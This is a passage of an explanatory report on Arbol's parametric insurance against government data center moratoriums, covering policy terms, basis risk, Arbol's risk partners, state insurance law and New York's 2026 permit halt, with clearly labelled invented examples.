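# Arbol's insurance against data center moratoriums

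## Why data center projects face local opposition and what delay costs

On October 20, 2026, Arbol, a small New York insurer known for weather insurance, launched a policy for companies that build or finance data centers in the United States. The policy pays a fixed sum when a government moratorium stops construction for longer than an agreed waiting period, according to Claims Journal's *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* (2026). A moratorium is a temporary government halt on accepting, approving or building a whole class of projects.

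A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers. Many of the new ones exist to train and run AI models, and they need a great deal of land and electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. In February 2026, more than 3,000 data centers were operating in the U.S. and at least 1,500 others were in development (Hatfield, 2026, *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*). The existing ones are mostly urban. Most of the new ones will go to rural areas (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*), so the officials who decide on them may never have handled one before. Some of the towns have no zoning at all (Levy, 2026, *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*).

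### From land option to construction

Wicks, in *Data center development*, describes one way a project can start. A broker who owns no land scouts for sites, makes a first check of the land and the power supply, and takes an option on a promising parcel, which is the right to buy it at an agreed price within a set time. The broker then offers the site to data center companies, which make their own checks. If the county turns against the project, the holder can let the option lapse and lose only the option fee and what was spent on consultants.

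The developer arranges power next, or at the same time. A development might need 100 to 500 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, and the local grid may not be able to supply it. The developer asks the utility to study a connection, joins a queue, and may have to pay for a new substation. Study fees and deposits cost more than the option did, but far less than the building. A site with secured power is valuable in itself. Maxx Kossof of The Missner Group, a Chicago developer, told Levy that developers who fear losing a zoning fight are considering selling as soon as they have power, because the power is useless without zoning approval.

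Zoning rules set which uses a town allows on which land, and they give local officials their widest say over a project. Reed Smith's *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers* advises developers to check first that the local ordinance provides for data centers. If it does not, the developer usually needs a rezoning, which requires a vote by a council or county board. Even where zoning permits data centers, a town can require further approval. Atlanta, for example, now requires a special-use permit for every new data center. *Data Center Site Selection and Development in the Age of AI*, from the commercial real estate association NAIOP, warns that comment periods and public hearings delay projects. By this stage the developer has paid for engineering drawings and lawyers, and probably for extending its option on the land.

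The developer then needs permits for things like the building, the exhaust from backup diesel generators and the discharge of water. States issue some of these permits, so a state can halt a project that the town has welcomed. A utility can also halt one. In April 2026, the water authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped committing water and sewer service to data centers for a year, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. That left a planned University of Michigan and Los Alamos facility without the water it needs to operate.

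The largest sums come late in a project. Foley & Lardner expects developers to need contracted, deliverable power before they can sign a tenant lease or close a construction loan. Once the loan closes, the developer draws on it to pay contractors and suppliers, sometimes billions of dollars. The project now under construction in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 2,400 people, will cost $16 billion, according to *Americans Are Angry About Data Centers and Politicians Are Feeling the Pressure* (Coster and Volcovici, 2026).

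Officials therefore have the most freedom to reject a project when the developer has spent the least. A moratorium upsets this order because a government can impose one at any time, even after a rezoning vote that the developer thought had settled the matter. Its wording and state law determine whether it applies to a project already under construction. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that such measures are affecting large campuses, some of which may already be funded.

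### What delay costs

Interest is the easiest cost of delay to calculate. Suppose a developer has drawn $1 billion of a construction loan at 7% a year. Interest comes to about $5.8 million a month, and during a halt there is no rent to pay it. The same halt before the loan closes would add almost no interest.

Builders also typically charge for keeping idle crews and cranes on site. If a builder sends them to another job instead, the developer pays to bring them back and may have to wait for them. Developers order transformers, generators and cooling equipment long before they need them because manufacturers have waiting lists, and the orders require deposits. A developer that cannot take delivery must store the equipment, resell it, or cancel the order and lose its place in line.

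A lease normally sets a date by which the data center must be ready, and a developer that misses it may owe damages or lose the tenant. Insurers already cover such losses when a storm or other natural disaster causes them. Reinsurance News, describing products from the insurer Descartes, mentions late start-up and broken service-level agreements, which are an operator's promises to customers about performance. Tenants can also limit their own exposure. In September 2026 Oracle cited force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party when events beyond its control intervene, to hold down its expenses on a disputed New Mexico project (Natarajan, Ford and Seligson, 2026, *Oracle Cites 'Force Majeure' on Controversial New Mexico Data Center*).

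These costs grow at different rates. Interest builds up daily, but a developer can lose a tenant all at once when a deadline passes, and may then lose the loan too. A three-month halt could do little harm to one project but end another that was two months from its deadline. That makes it hard to choose a fixed sum in advance.

Large companies now treat local opposition as a business risk. Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its risks in an October 2025 securities filing, Levy reported. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 106 projects, worth about $198 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, according to Claims Journal.

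### Why residents object and why companies want to build

Many residents worry about their electricity bills. Data centers use roughly 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and the share could reach 12% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Utilities have to build for that demand, and Mural attributes part of the recent rise in power prices to the cost of building. People whose bills have already gone up expect a data center to raise them further.

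US data centers used an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times the 2014 figure, but the residents in Levy's account worried about their own wells and aquifers. They also objected to the constant hum of servers, the diesel generators and the loss of farmland. Tammie Bruneau, who leads the opposition in Saline Township, told Coster and Volcovici that most people there are "interested in protecting the farmland".

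Secrecy makes local opposition worse. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state and local officials knew about a proposed campus for a year before residents did. Residents found out only when the city released internal emails in response to a public records request. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," said Jonathan Thornton, a realtor who lives across the road from the site. In Augusta, Georgia, officials first authorized a $2 billion data center in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who had bought a house ten minutes' walk away, learned of it only after the approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having Much Say* (2026).

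Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports how often opponents gave each reason when asked in April 2026 to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Secrecy is not among the reasons Gallup reports, perhaps because people discover it only when they fight a particular project.

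The industry's case is mainly economic. Companies promise jobs, growth and tax revenue, and one project in Matthews, North Carolina, would have funded half the city's budget. In Gallup's survey, 55% of supporters named jobs as a reason for their support. Companies also argue that they must have capacity ready before customers ask for it. The Trump administration has made data centers a strategic priority and treats them as a measure of American strength. Some in the industry think opponents are spreading falsehoods about air and water pollution, while others concede that developers have handled communities badly. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told Levy that the industry is discussing how to do "a better job of community engagement".

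Opponents dispute the economic case for data centers. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) argues that a data center can run with only a few dozen employees, and that states that have calculated the return lose between 52 and 70 cents on every dollar of sales tax they forgo. AI Now is campaigning to stop or slow construction, and only a few states have made this calculation. The two sides disagree about jobs partly because they are counting different ones, since building a data center takes far more people than running one.

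Public opinion has quickly become more negative about data centers. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults conducted between July 20 and August 9, 2026, 49% said data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, up from 30% in January (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). Six in ten said they would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a report cited in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). A county with no data centers and no history of opposing them can therefore still turn against the first one proposed there.

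### A moratorium and a refusal

Opposition can end in a moratorium or in the refusal of one project, and the difference matters for insurance. Officials refuse a project after reviewing what the developer wants to build and where. The developer can then change the plan, sue, or try another town. In Matthews, the developers withdrew before a vote, after the mayor told them they faced unanimous defeat.

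A moratorium applies to every project in a class, regardless of merit. Unlike a permanent ban, it is meant to end, so a developer can wait for it to do so. Governments generally use the time to write rules they lack. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium to learn from a data center under development next door, Mural reports. New York's order covers data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more and lasts until the state finalizes its standards, which the governor's office expects to take up to a year, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

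A moratorium is also much easier to insure than a refusal, because it is a dated public act and does not usually depend on how well one developer behaved. An insurer that covered refusals would pay for poor sites and careless applications.

### The insurance terms

A premium is the price a policyholder pays for cover. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and expects to pay claims to only some of them in any year. It may also pass on part of its risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If an insurer has promised to pay up to $50 million but can afford to lose only $10 million, it can pay reinsurers to take on the other $40 million.

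Most commercial insurance is indemnity insurance, which pays for a loss the policyholder has proved, up to a limit. Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a defined event, called the trigger, occurs, without measuring the actual loss.

Rain delays on a building site show the difference between indemnity and parametric insurance. If a wet April cost a builder $180,000 in wages and crane hire, an indemnity policy covering such losses would pay that amount, less any share the builder had agreed to bear, some time after the insurer had checked the builder's records. A parametric policy might instead pay $20,000 for each day on which a named weather station recorded more than an inch of rain. Six such days would bring the builder $120,000, which is $60,000 less than it lost, but the insurer could pay quickly because it would only have to check the station's data. The builder would still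 receive the $120,000 if its crews had worked indoors on those days at no loss, and it would get nothing if the storms had soaked the site but missed the station.

Zurich North America offers similar cover for data center construction. The parametric part of its package covers rain and wind losses up to an average of $50,000 a day and $1 million in total, according to Business Insurance's *Zurich launches data center insurance program*. That total would pay a little over five days of interest on the $1 billion loan in the earlier example.

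Arbol's parametric weather policies have used triggers such as rainfall, wind speed and temperature (InsuranceNewsNet, *Beazley launches parametric climate risk management product with new Lloyd's coverholder Arbol*). Its moratorium policy is also parametric, but the trigger is a government order instead of a weather reading (Evans, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*).

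## What Arbol's policy covers and how it pays

Arbol's Data Center Regulatory Moratorium Cover transfers "the risk of government action halting or suspending data centre construction", according to Reinsurance News' *Data centre* news list.

### Who can buy it and which acts count

Developers and their financiers can both buy the policy. Lenders have reason to buy it because a halt can leave the borrower unable to pay interest. A $20 million payout would cover about three and a half months of interest on the $1 billion loan described earlier. Lenders commonly require borrowers to buy property insurance that names the lender as a recipient of any payout, and they could require the same with this policy. It is unclear whether a lender and a developer could each insure the same project.

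A covered action is a government act that can trigger the policy. Claims Journal reports that Siddhartha Jha, Arbol's founder and chief executive, complained that ordinary political risk insurance ignores county board votes, so the policy presumably covers local moratoriums as well as state ones.

Many moratoriums only stop officials from accepting applications or issuing permits, so a developer that already holds all its permits may be able to keep building. A developer still waiting for a permit cannot start, but the government has not halted any construction there. The launch reports use the word "construction," so whether that developer could collect depends on the policy's exact wording. The premium depends partly on permit categories, so Arbol probably asks which permits a project still needs, and the policy may list them.

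Governments can also slow projects without a moratorium. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order tightening oversight of data centers. Such oversight can delay a project by months, but under the reported terms the policy would not pay out unless the oversight stopped construction altogether.

The waiting period works like a deductible, because the developer bears the losses from the first weeks or months of every halt before the insurance pays. A longer waiting period should make the policy cheaper, because governments will lift some moratoriums before the insurer has to pay.

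The buyer and insurer also have to agree on how to count the days. A contract might require 90 uninterrupted days. If a county adopts a 60-day moratorium and then extends it by another 60, the developer meets that requirement only if the extension counts as part of the same moratorium. If a judge suspends a moratorium on day 80 and a higher court restores it a month later, the developer may have to start counting again.

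### An example with invented figures

Suppose a policy pays $20 million once a moratorium has been in effect for 90 days. These figures and the losses in the table are invented and do not come from Arbol.

| Length of halt | Developer's loss | Payout | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $12 million | Nothing | $12 million short |
| One year | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million ahead |
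| One year | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million short |

The $12 million is roughly two months' interest on the same $1 billion loan. A developer that has paid only for a land option, consultants and some deposits might lose $5 million from a one-year halt, while one that has drawn its loan and has crews on site could easily lose $60 million. Both get the same payout, because nobody measures the loss.

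All three rows show basis risk, the chance that a parametric payout differs from the loss suffered. Jamaica faced this risk with a $150 million catastrophe bond arranged through the World Bank, in which investors put up money that the country receives if a storm meets set conditions. Hurricane Beryl did significant damage in 2024, but its air pressure did not meet the threshold, so Jamaica received nothing. After Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica received the full $150 million from the same bond by December, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

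A county lifts a moratorium when its new rules are ready or the votes change, which could happen on day 89. The data center developer would then miss a $20 million payout by one day, much as Jamaica narrowly missed a payout from its catastrophe bond after Hurricane Beryl. The delay can also continue after the moratorium ends. If the county lifts it on day 80 and then requires data centers to stand 1,000 feet from any house, a developer with a narrow site may have to redesign the campus or abandon it, and the policy would still pay nothing.

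Developers can reduce basis risk by choosing the sum carefully. Arbol says it does this for its reinsurance clients by basing payouts on their own data and past losses. A data center developer has no history of moratorium losses, but it can estimate what each month of delay would cost. A sum that suits a developer holding only a land option will be far too small after it closes its construction loan, so it would need to buy more cover as the project advances.

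A payout that grew with the length of the halt would also fit the losses better. If the policy paid $6 million for every full 30 days after the first 60, it would pay $60 million for a one-year halt, matching the loss in the last row. Such a policy would cost more, and it would pay the developer that lost $5 million far more than its loss. The launch reports describe a single predetermined amount and do not mention payments in steps.

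In return for accepting basis risk, the developer gets a fast payout, and both it and its lender know the amount before the halt. Arbol's record with weather is encouraging. Its parametric reinsurance programs paid out $20 million within a month of Hurricane Milton's landfall in Florida in October 2024, according to Reinsurance News' *Arbol*.

A moratorium may be harder to verify than a weather event. Arbol promises its weather customers "no room for disputes or delays". The date of a moratorium is as easy to establish as a rainfall reading, but its scope may not be. An order can exempt projects that already hold permits, or leave it unclear whether a half-approved campus counts as one project or several. An insurer and a developer could interpret the same ordinance differently, with $20 million at stake.

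### Where Arbol sells it and what affects the premium

Arbol offers the policy nationwide, except in places with active moratoriums, where it says the cost would be prohibitive. Over many policies, an insurer has to charge at least the payout multiplied by the chance of paying it. If that chance is 5%, $20 million of cover costs at least $1 million, before expenses and profit. If officials have just imposed a one-year halt and the waiting period is 90 days, the chance is close to 100%, so the premium would be close to the full $20 million.

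Arbol doesn't sell new policies in a place that already has a moratorium, and how much of the country that excludes depends on what it means by a place. New York's order spares smaller data centers, so Arbol might still insure one there against a town moratorium. The excluded area could grow quickly. Stock and Thornton (2026) reported on November 6, 2026, just after the midterm elections, that some 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states that want a pause. Arbol can keep selling in any of those states that hasn't yet imposed one, presumably at a higher price.

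Jha told Claims Journal that the spread of bans did not worry him, because political attitudes keep changing and the largest technology companies are getting better at dealing with communities. He may be right over several years, but that is less help to a developer whose county votes next month.

A developer therefore has to buy the policy before a moratorium begins, and needs long-lasting cover because years can pass between the land option and the opening of a data center. If a moratorium begins in the eleventh month of a one-year policy, the policy could expire before the waiting period ends. A well-drafted policy would pay for any halt that began during its term. Without that clause, the developer would have to renew while the moratorium was in effect.

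Premiums vary sharply by location, permit category and project. To set them, Arbol looks at the region's water supply, grid capacity and power rates, and at how the jurisdiction has treated data centers in the past. Arbol has not explained how much weight each factor carries. It probably considers the regional factors because officials have a reason to impose a moratorium where water or electricity is short, and residents whose bills are already high are more likely to demand one.

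These factors can't predict every moratorium. A county with plenty of water and cheap power attracts developers, and a rush of applications can lead to a moratorium. A rural county facing its first proposal has no record to study. Nearby events also matter, as they did in Merrillville, whose own history would not have predicted its moratorium.

### Arbol and the companies behind its policies

Jha founded Arbol in 2018, after more than 13 years in finance. According to *What AI-Native Insurance Actually Looks Like* (Jha, 2026), he had been a vice president of interest rate strategy at J.P. Morgan and had run a portfolio of agricultural futures worth over $100 million. Claims Journal also describes him as a former strategist at the investment firm Citadel. Arbol began with parametric insurance for farmers and later moved into energy, storms and wildfire. Investors put $60 million into the company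 in 2024.

Data centers are a recent interest. In September 2026, the month Arbol began approaching customers for the moratorium policy, Jha argued that insurers would have to rethink how they model risk as billions of dollars flowed into data center projects (Willard 2026: *Data centre build-out will force industry to rethink approaches to risk modeling*).

Arbol handled about $225 million in gross written premiums in 2025, up from $2 million in 2020, when it began offering insurance. The total grew about 2.6-fold a year on average, and Jha expects it to double again in 2026. Gross written premiums are everything customers pay for their policies, before the insurer passes any of it to reinsurers, so they don't show how much money Arbol keeps or how much it could lose.

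This makes it important to know who would pay a claim. Claims Journal calls Arbol a boutique insurer, while Evans calls it an underwriter. An underwriter decides which risks to accept and at what price, and it may pay claims with its own money or act on behalf of another company that pays them. In most of Arbol's parametric business, another company pays the claims.

Insurance Journal (2021) reported, for example, that Arbol's Bermuda arm, Arbol Underwriters Ltd., had registered there as an insurance agent, which means that it arranges cover and does not carry the risk. Customers would buy Arbol-designed policies from "fronting" insurers, which issue policies under their own licenses and pass most of the risk on. The risk would then go to SIG Re, a Bermuda reinsurer belonging to the trading firm Susquehanna, which had appointed Arbol's subsidiary as its agent. The arrangement was made for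 climate risks, and nothing published connects it to the moratorium policy.

Arbol has used similar arrangements elsewhere. In 2023 it launched weather cover with the insurer Beazley as a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A coverholder issues policies on behalf of the Lloyd's members who carry the risk. The broker Guy Carpenter was responsible for finding the insurers' money, according to InsuranceNewsNet. Later that year Arbol opened a London agency that also works with outside insurers. Arbol named International Risk Solutions as the intermediary that placed its 2025 wildfire policy.

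The exception is Lilypad, a subsidiary that does carry risk. It sells ordinary indemnity insurance to US homeowners, Arbol's first move into that market, according to Artemis' *Arbol aims to grow TAM of parametric through subsidiary Lilypad*. Lilypad acquired a Florida insurer, Centauri, in September 2024 and now operates in nine coastal states. If the $225 million includes Lilypad's premiums, part of Arbol's growth came from that purchase.

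Jha says that before Hurricane Milton came ashore, Arbol's model predicted a $4.9 million loss on Lilypad's policies, and that the actual loss was the same. The prediction is impressive, but it covers only one storm. The loss also shows that Arbol's group has some of its own money at stake in Florida homes.

Lilypad probably does not write the moratorium policy. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Centauri Specialty Insurance Company* (2025) lists the kinds of insurance that Centauri may write, among them fire, homeowners, commercial multi-peril and liability. None of them obviously covers a government moratorium.

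Arbol also advertises its own "dedicated risk capacity", meaning money to back policies, but does not say whose money it is. It may well keep a share of the moratorium risk, but it is unlikely to keep most of it. Twelve policies of $20 million each would cost $240 million if one state halted all twelve projects, more than all the premiums Arbol handled in 2025. Arbol probably designs and prices the policy while other companies carry most of the risk, but this is an inference from its past business.

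### Reported demand and sales since the launch

Jha says that companies representing tens of billions of dollars in data center construction have lined up to buy the policy since September. This is the only public figure for demand, and it comes from the seller. It measures the value of the projects, not the amount of insurance. For example, ten developers who each asked for a quote on a $2 billion data center would represent $20 billion in construction. If each bought $20 million of cover, the total insured would be $200 million, and at a 5% premium they would pay a total of $10 million.

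Many developers who ask for a quote may not buy. Asking a broker for one costs almost nothing and is sensible when nearby counties are debating moratoriums. Some developers will find the premium too high or the waiting period too long. Others will learn that their site is in an excluded place, or that Arbol's backers will not offer enough cover to matter on a multibillion-dollar project.

No sale of the policy is publicly known. Reinsurance News' list of data center stories, which runs to November 11, three weeks after the launch, includes the launch but no sale or claim. This is only weak evidence that Arbol has sold nothing, since neither insurers nor developers have to announce a private contract. A developer might prefer to keep quiet, because a county board could take the purchase as a sign that the developer expects opposition.

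The absence of claims means even less, because a policy with a 90-day waiting period could not have paid before January 19, 2027, even if a developer had bought it on launch day and its county had adopted a moratorium the next morning.

### How state law treats a fixed payment

States regulate insurance in the US, and their laws developed around policies that compensate for a loss. California's Insurance Code defines insurance as a contract to indemnify someone against loss, damage or liability arising from an uncertain event. New York's definition requires that the event harm a material interest of the policyholder. Rules like these separate insurance from gambling. A developer with land and a loan in a county has something to lose from a moratorium there, unlike a stranger who merely expects one.

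A developer that loses $5 million and receives $20 million has profited from its insurance, which the indemnity principle is meant to prevent. Insurers can deal with this by requiring the policyholder to confirm in writing that it lost at least as much as the policy pays, or by limiting the payment to the loss. If Arbol's policy limited the payment this way, the developer in the second row of the table would receive $5 million, but the developer that lost $60 million would still receive only $20 million.

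On November 16, 2026, Ceres, a nonprofit that leads a coalition of investors and environmental groups, published *New California legal opinion sets guardrails for parametric insurance deployment* (Willard, 2026). The word "guardrails" implies that insurers may sell parametric cover in California if they meet certain conditions. Ceres is best known for its work on climate, so the discussion probably centers on storms and wildfires and may not settle much about government orders. An opinion on California law also would not bind New York or Texas.

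A company that wants a fixed payment that doesn't depend on having suffered a loss can buy a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on some price or measurement. Arbol also has experience with derivatives, and in January 2024 it announced a trade in options on an index of California water prices. But derivatives are regulated differently from insurance, and Arbol has presented the moratorium product as insurance.

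To sell a policy nationwide, an insurer generally needs a license in each state or has to use the surplus lines market, where states let specialist insurers without a local license cover unusual risks. A policy this new would fit in surplus lines. But most states' guaranty funds, which pay some claims when an insurer fails, do not protect surplus lines customers, so the developer would be relying on the financial strength of an insurer whose name is not yet public.

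### Arbol's cover for AI chips

On November 19, 2026, a month after the moratorium policy, Arbol launched another product for people who finance data centers. It is parametric insurance for the residual value of GPUs, according to *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk* (Willard, 2026). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Their residual value is what an owner can sell them for after using them.

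Lenders care about this price because many of them accept chips as security for loans. If a borrower defaults, the lender sells the chips and loses money if they fetch less than the outstanding debt. Lenders have little price data to guide them, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, because buyers and sellers negotiate rentals privately and there is no active derivatives market to provide a reference price. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this lack of data because it publishes its own GPU rental index, but the lack is a real problem for a parametric insurer too. A policy that pays when chip prices fall below a certain level needs a price that both sides trust.

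The risk transfer company Barker insured chip values before Arbol did. In March 2026 it began covering loans made through the lending platform USD.AI, with backing from the reinsurer Munich Re. Barker's cover applies when a borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than Barker had predicted, according to Musselwhite (2026), in *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re*. The payment therefore depends on an actual sale, whereas a parametric policy would normally pay based on an agreed measure of the market.

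A moratorium can expose a lender to both construction delays and falling chip values. If a county stops construction after a developer has taken delivery of its chips, the chips lose value in storage as newer models come out. The moratorium policy would help cover interest during the halt but would pay nothing extra for the chips' lost value. A chip policy would pay only if the market price fell far enough, however long the halt lasted.

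### What Arbol has not made public

The most important missing figures are the premium and the limit, the most a policy will pay. Limits on other parametric products vary widely. Arbol's wildfire policy offers up to $10 million, while Descartes Underwriting's *Descartes Launches Parametric Insurance Protection of Up to $140M for Data Centers* (2026) describes coverage of up to $140 million for natural disasters. On the $1 billion loan in the earlier example, $10 million would pay for less than two months of interest and $140 million would pay for two years. A moratorium policy with the larger limit could therefore keep a project from failing, while the smaller limit would help little.

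The launch reports also leave out several terms that a developer would need before it could compare the policy with simply keeping more cash in reserve:

- The name and credit rating of the insurer that issues the policy, and of any reinsurers behind it.
- The range of waiting periods on offer, and whether an interrupted or extended moratorium counts as one halt.
- The length of the policy, and whether the insurer can cancel or reprice it when a county starts to debate a moratorium.
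- Whether a halt on permits or utility connections counts if construction has not begun.
- Whether the developer has to show any loss at all.
- Who decides if the developer and the insurer disagree about what an order means.

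## New York's one-year halt on permits

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide data center moratorium. Arbol launched its policy three months later, too late for developers there to insure against the moratorium. New York is still a good test of the policy because the state halted permits but not construction, and the policy reportedly covers halts to construction.

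### From the legislature's bill to the governor's order

In late May, Governor Kathy Hochul showed no interest in a statewide moratorium and called data center siting "a local decision for municipalities," according to French (2026), in *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium*.

On June 4, legislators passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act anyway, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both totals slightly exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though the legislature rarely tries to. The bill would put a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It would also require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by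 2030, as Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*.

Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Her office said it was complex and needed more work. On July 14, she issued Executive Order No. 62, which took effect immediately. The order applies only to data centers that use or can use 50 megawatts or more.

The higher threshold probably makes little difference to the total capacity affected, though it matters much more to the developer of a small project. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of those requests had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Weiser, in *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, counts 38 large data centers waiting to connect, an average of roughly 300 megawatts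 each.

### Which permits stop

The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a large data center. A permit is discretionary if officials can refuse it or attach conditions after weighing a project's effects. Depending on the site, a data center may need such permits for wetlands, air pollution or water.

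Officials can still grant ministerial approvals, which they must give to anyone who meets fixed requirements. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) gives the example of registering under an existing general permit for water discharges. The state writes a general permit in advance to cover a whole class of activities. Towns and counties can also keep issuing zoning approvals and building permits. A large data center could therefore go ahead if it needed no discretionary state permit, but few projects of that size are likely to avoid needing one.

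The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts applications that the department had declared complete before July 14. Applications filed before then but not yet declared complete have to wait, so two developers who applied on the same day could be treated differently.

Developers can't easily avoid the order by relabeling or splitting a project. The department may require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to a data center (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count as one data center, so two 40-megawatt halls side by side would exceed the limit.

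The bill exempts any project that has begun construction by the date the law takes effect. DLA Piper warns that the order has no such exemption, so a developer that has broken ground but still needs a discretionary state permit could be stuck.

### The review that ends the halt

The halt ends when the Department of Public Service, the state agency that oversees utilities, submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings. The statement must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also take public comments and hold a hearing.

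Lawyers disagree about whether this work has a deadline. Kosek and Lee write that the final statement is due within 12 months, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) finds no deadline for it in the order. Kosek and Lee agree that the findings, not a calendar date, end the halt, so they treat one year as a target. If the state is late, developers could still be waiting after July 14, 2027.

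Some of the state's other tasks do have deadlines. The department must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish proposals for connecting large electricity users by February 12, 2027. It must also consider making data centers pay into an insurance pool. The pool would protect the public if a utility built equipment for a data center that never opened, so it would not replace Arbol's insurance against moratoriums.

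A third agency, Empire State Development, had to publish guidance to help towns negotiate with developers. According to Weiser, a county legislator who wants stricter rules, the state is encouraging communities to seek benefits worth at least $1 million per megawatt. A developer that waited out the halt could then be asked for $100 million on a 100-megawatt project, five times the $20 million payout in the earlier example.

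The review has moved slowly enough to make a delay plausible. On September 17, the Public Service Commission, which the department serves, issued a draft of what the review would cover, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026) reports that 56 legislators asked for a longer comment period and hearings across the state. The commission extended the 30-day comment period by two weeks, to November 4. That day, 24 groups complained that the draft dealt mainly with grid connections and neglected bills, air and water, according to *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that joined the complaint.

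The state then had a little over eight months left to draft the statement, take comments on it and finish it within a year. A broader review would probably take longer. The groups asking for one may not mind, since the halt continues in the meantime.

The order remains in effect. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* says lawsuits are likely but that none were known at publication. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, written after a July 28 court hearing, describes suits against moratoriums in Texas, North Carolina and California but none in New York. A developer that sued could argue that the governor exceeded her authority, or claim vested rights, which let a sufficiently advanced project continue under the old rules.

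The bill may also become law. In the summer, Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto it by the end of the year. On December 2, it was on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Two days later, Hochul published an opinion article about data centers, and Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) applauded her for indicating in it that she would sign the bill. Earthjustice wants the bill to pass and may have read her article too optimistically. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it, so the 20-megawatt threshold could still change.

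If the bill's one-year halt began at the end of December 2026, the order and the bill together could leave a 100-megawatt project without state permits for about 17 months. A policy with a single fixed payment could pay twice only if it treated the order and the law as separate events and allowed more than one claim.

### Three invented projects

The table compares two invented versions of an Arbol policy for three invented projects. It assumes that Arbol sold the policies in New York in the spring of 2026, that each pays $20 million after a 90-day waiting period, and that projects without permits need at least one discretionary permit from the state. The order reached its 90th day on October 12.

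| Project | Effect of the order | Effect of the bill, if signed | If the policy covers only halted construction | If it also covers halted permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 megawatts, no permits | None | State permits stop | No payout | Payout only if the bill takes effect |
| 100 megawatts, no permits | State permits stop | State permits stop | Probably no payout | Payout |
| 100 megawatts, fully permitted and under construction | None | None | No payout | No payout |

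The developer of the 30-megawatt project can apply for permits as usual, provided the site is limited to 30 megawatts. The order applies according to how much power a data center can consume, so a small first phase could fall under it if the developer had equipped the campus for 90 megawatts. If Hochul signs the bill, this project's permits would stop too, and a policy bought in the spring might then pay in 2027 if it had not expired. If a developer asked for a quote in December 2026, the insurer would also know about the bill.

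The 100-megawatt project without permits is the hardest to judge, because the order did not interrupt any construction. Its developer can still seek zoning approval and try to win over the neighbors. *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026) reports that TeraWulf, for example, planned an open house on December 1 about its proposed data center in Lansing.

Even if the policy covered construction that a government had kept from starting, the insurer might dispute when the waiting period began. If the developer had planned to break ground on March 1, 2027, the order would not yet have delayed construction on October 12, 2026, so the insurer could argue that the 90 days should start in March. They would then end on May 30, and the developer would collect only if the state had not finished its review by then. Officials would still need months to process the application after the halt ended, and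 those months would probably not count toward the waiting period.

The developer could also shrink the project, and Davis Polk suggests that clients consider going below 50 megawatts. Cutting the plan from 100 megawatts to 49 would let the developer apply for permits at once, but it would lose about half its capacity. Its ability to collect on the insurance would then depend on whether the policy covered the original 100-megawatt plan or any data center on the site.

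Construction continues on the fully permitted project, so its developer has no loss and no claim. According to Kosek and Lee, nothing in the order's text stops the renewal of existing permits for ongoing construction, but they advise builders to confirm this with the department, which could interpret the order more broadly. A design change could also require a new permit, which the order would block.

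### Halting permits and halting construction

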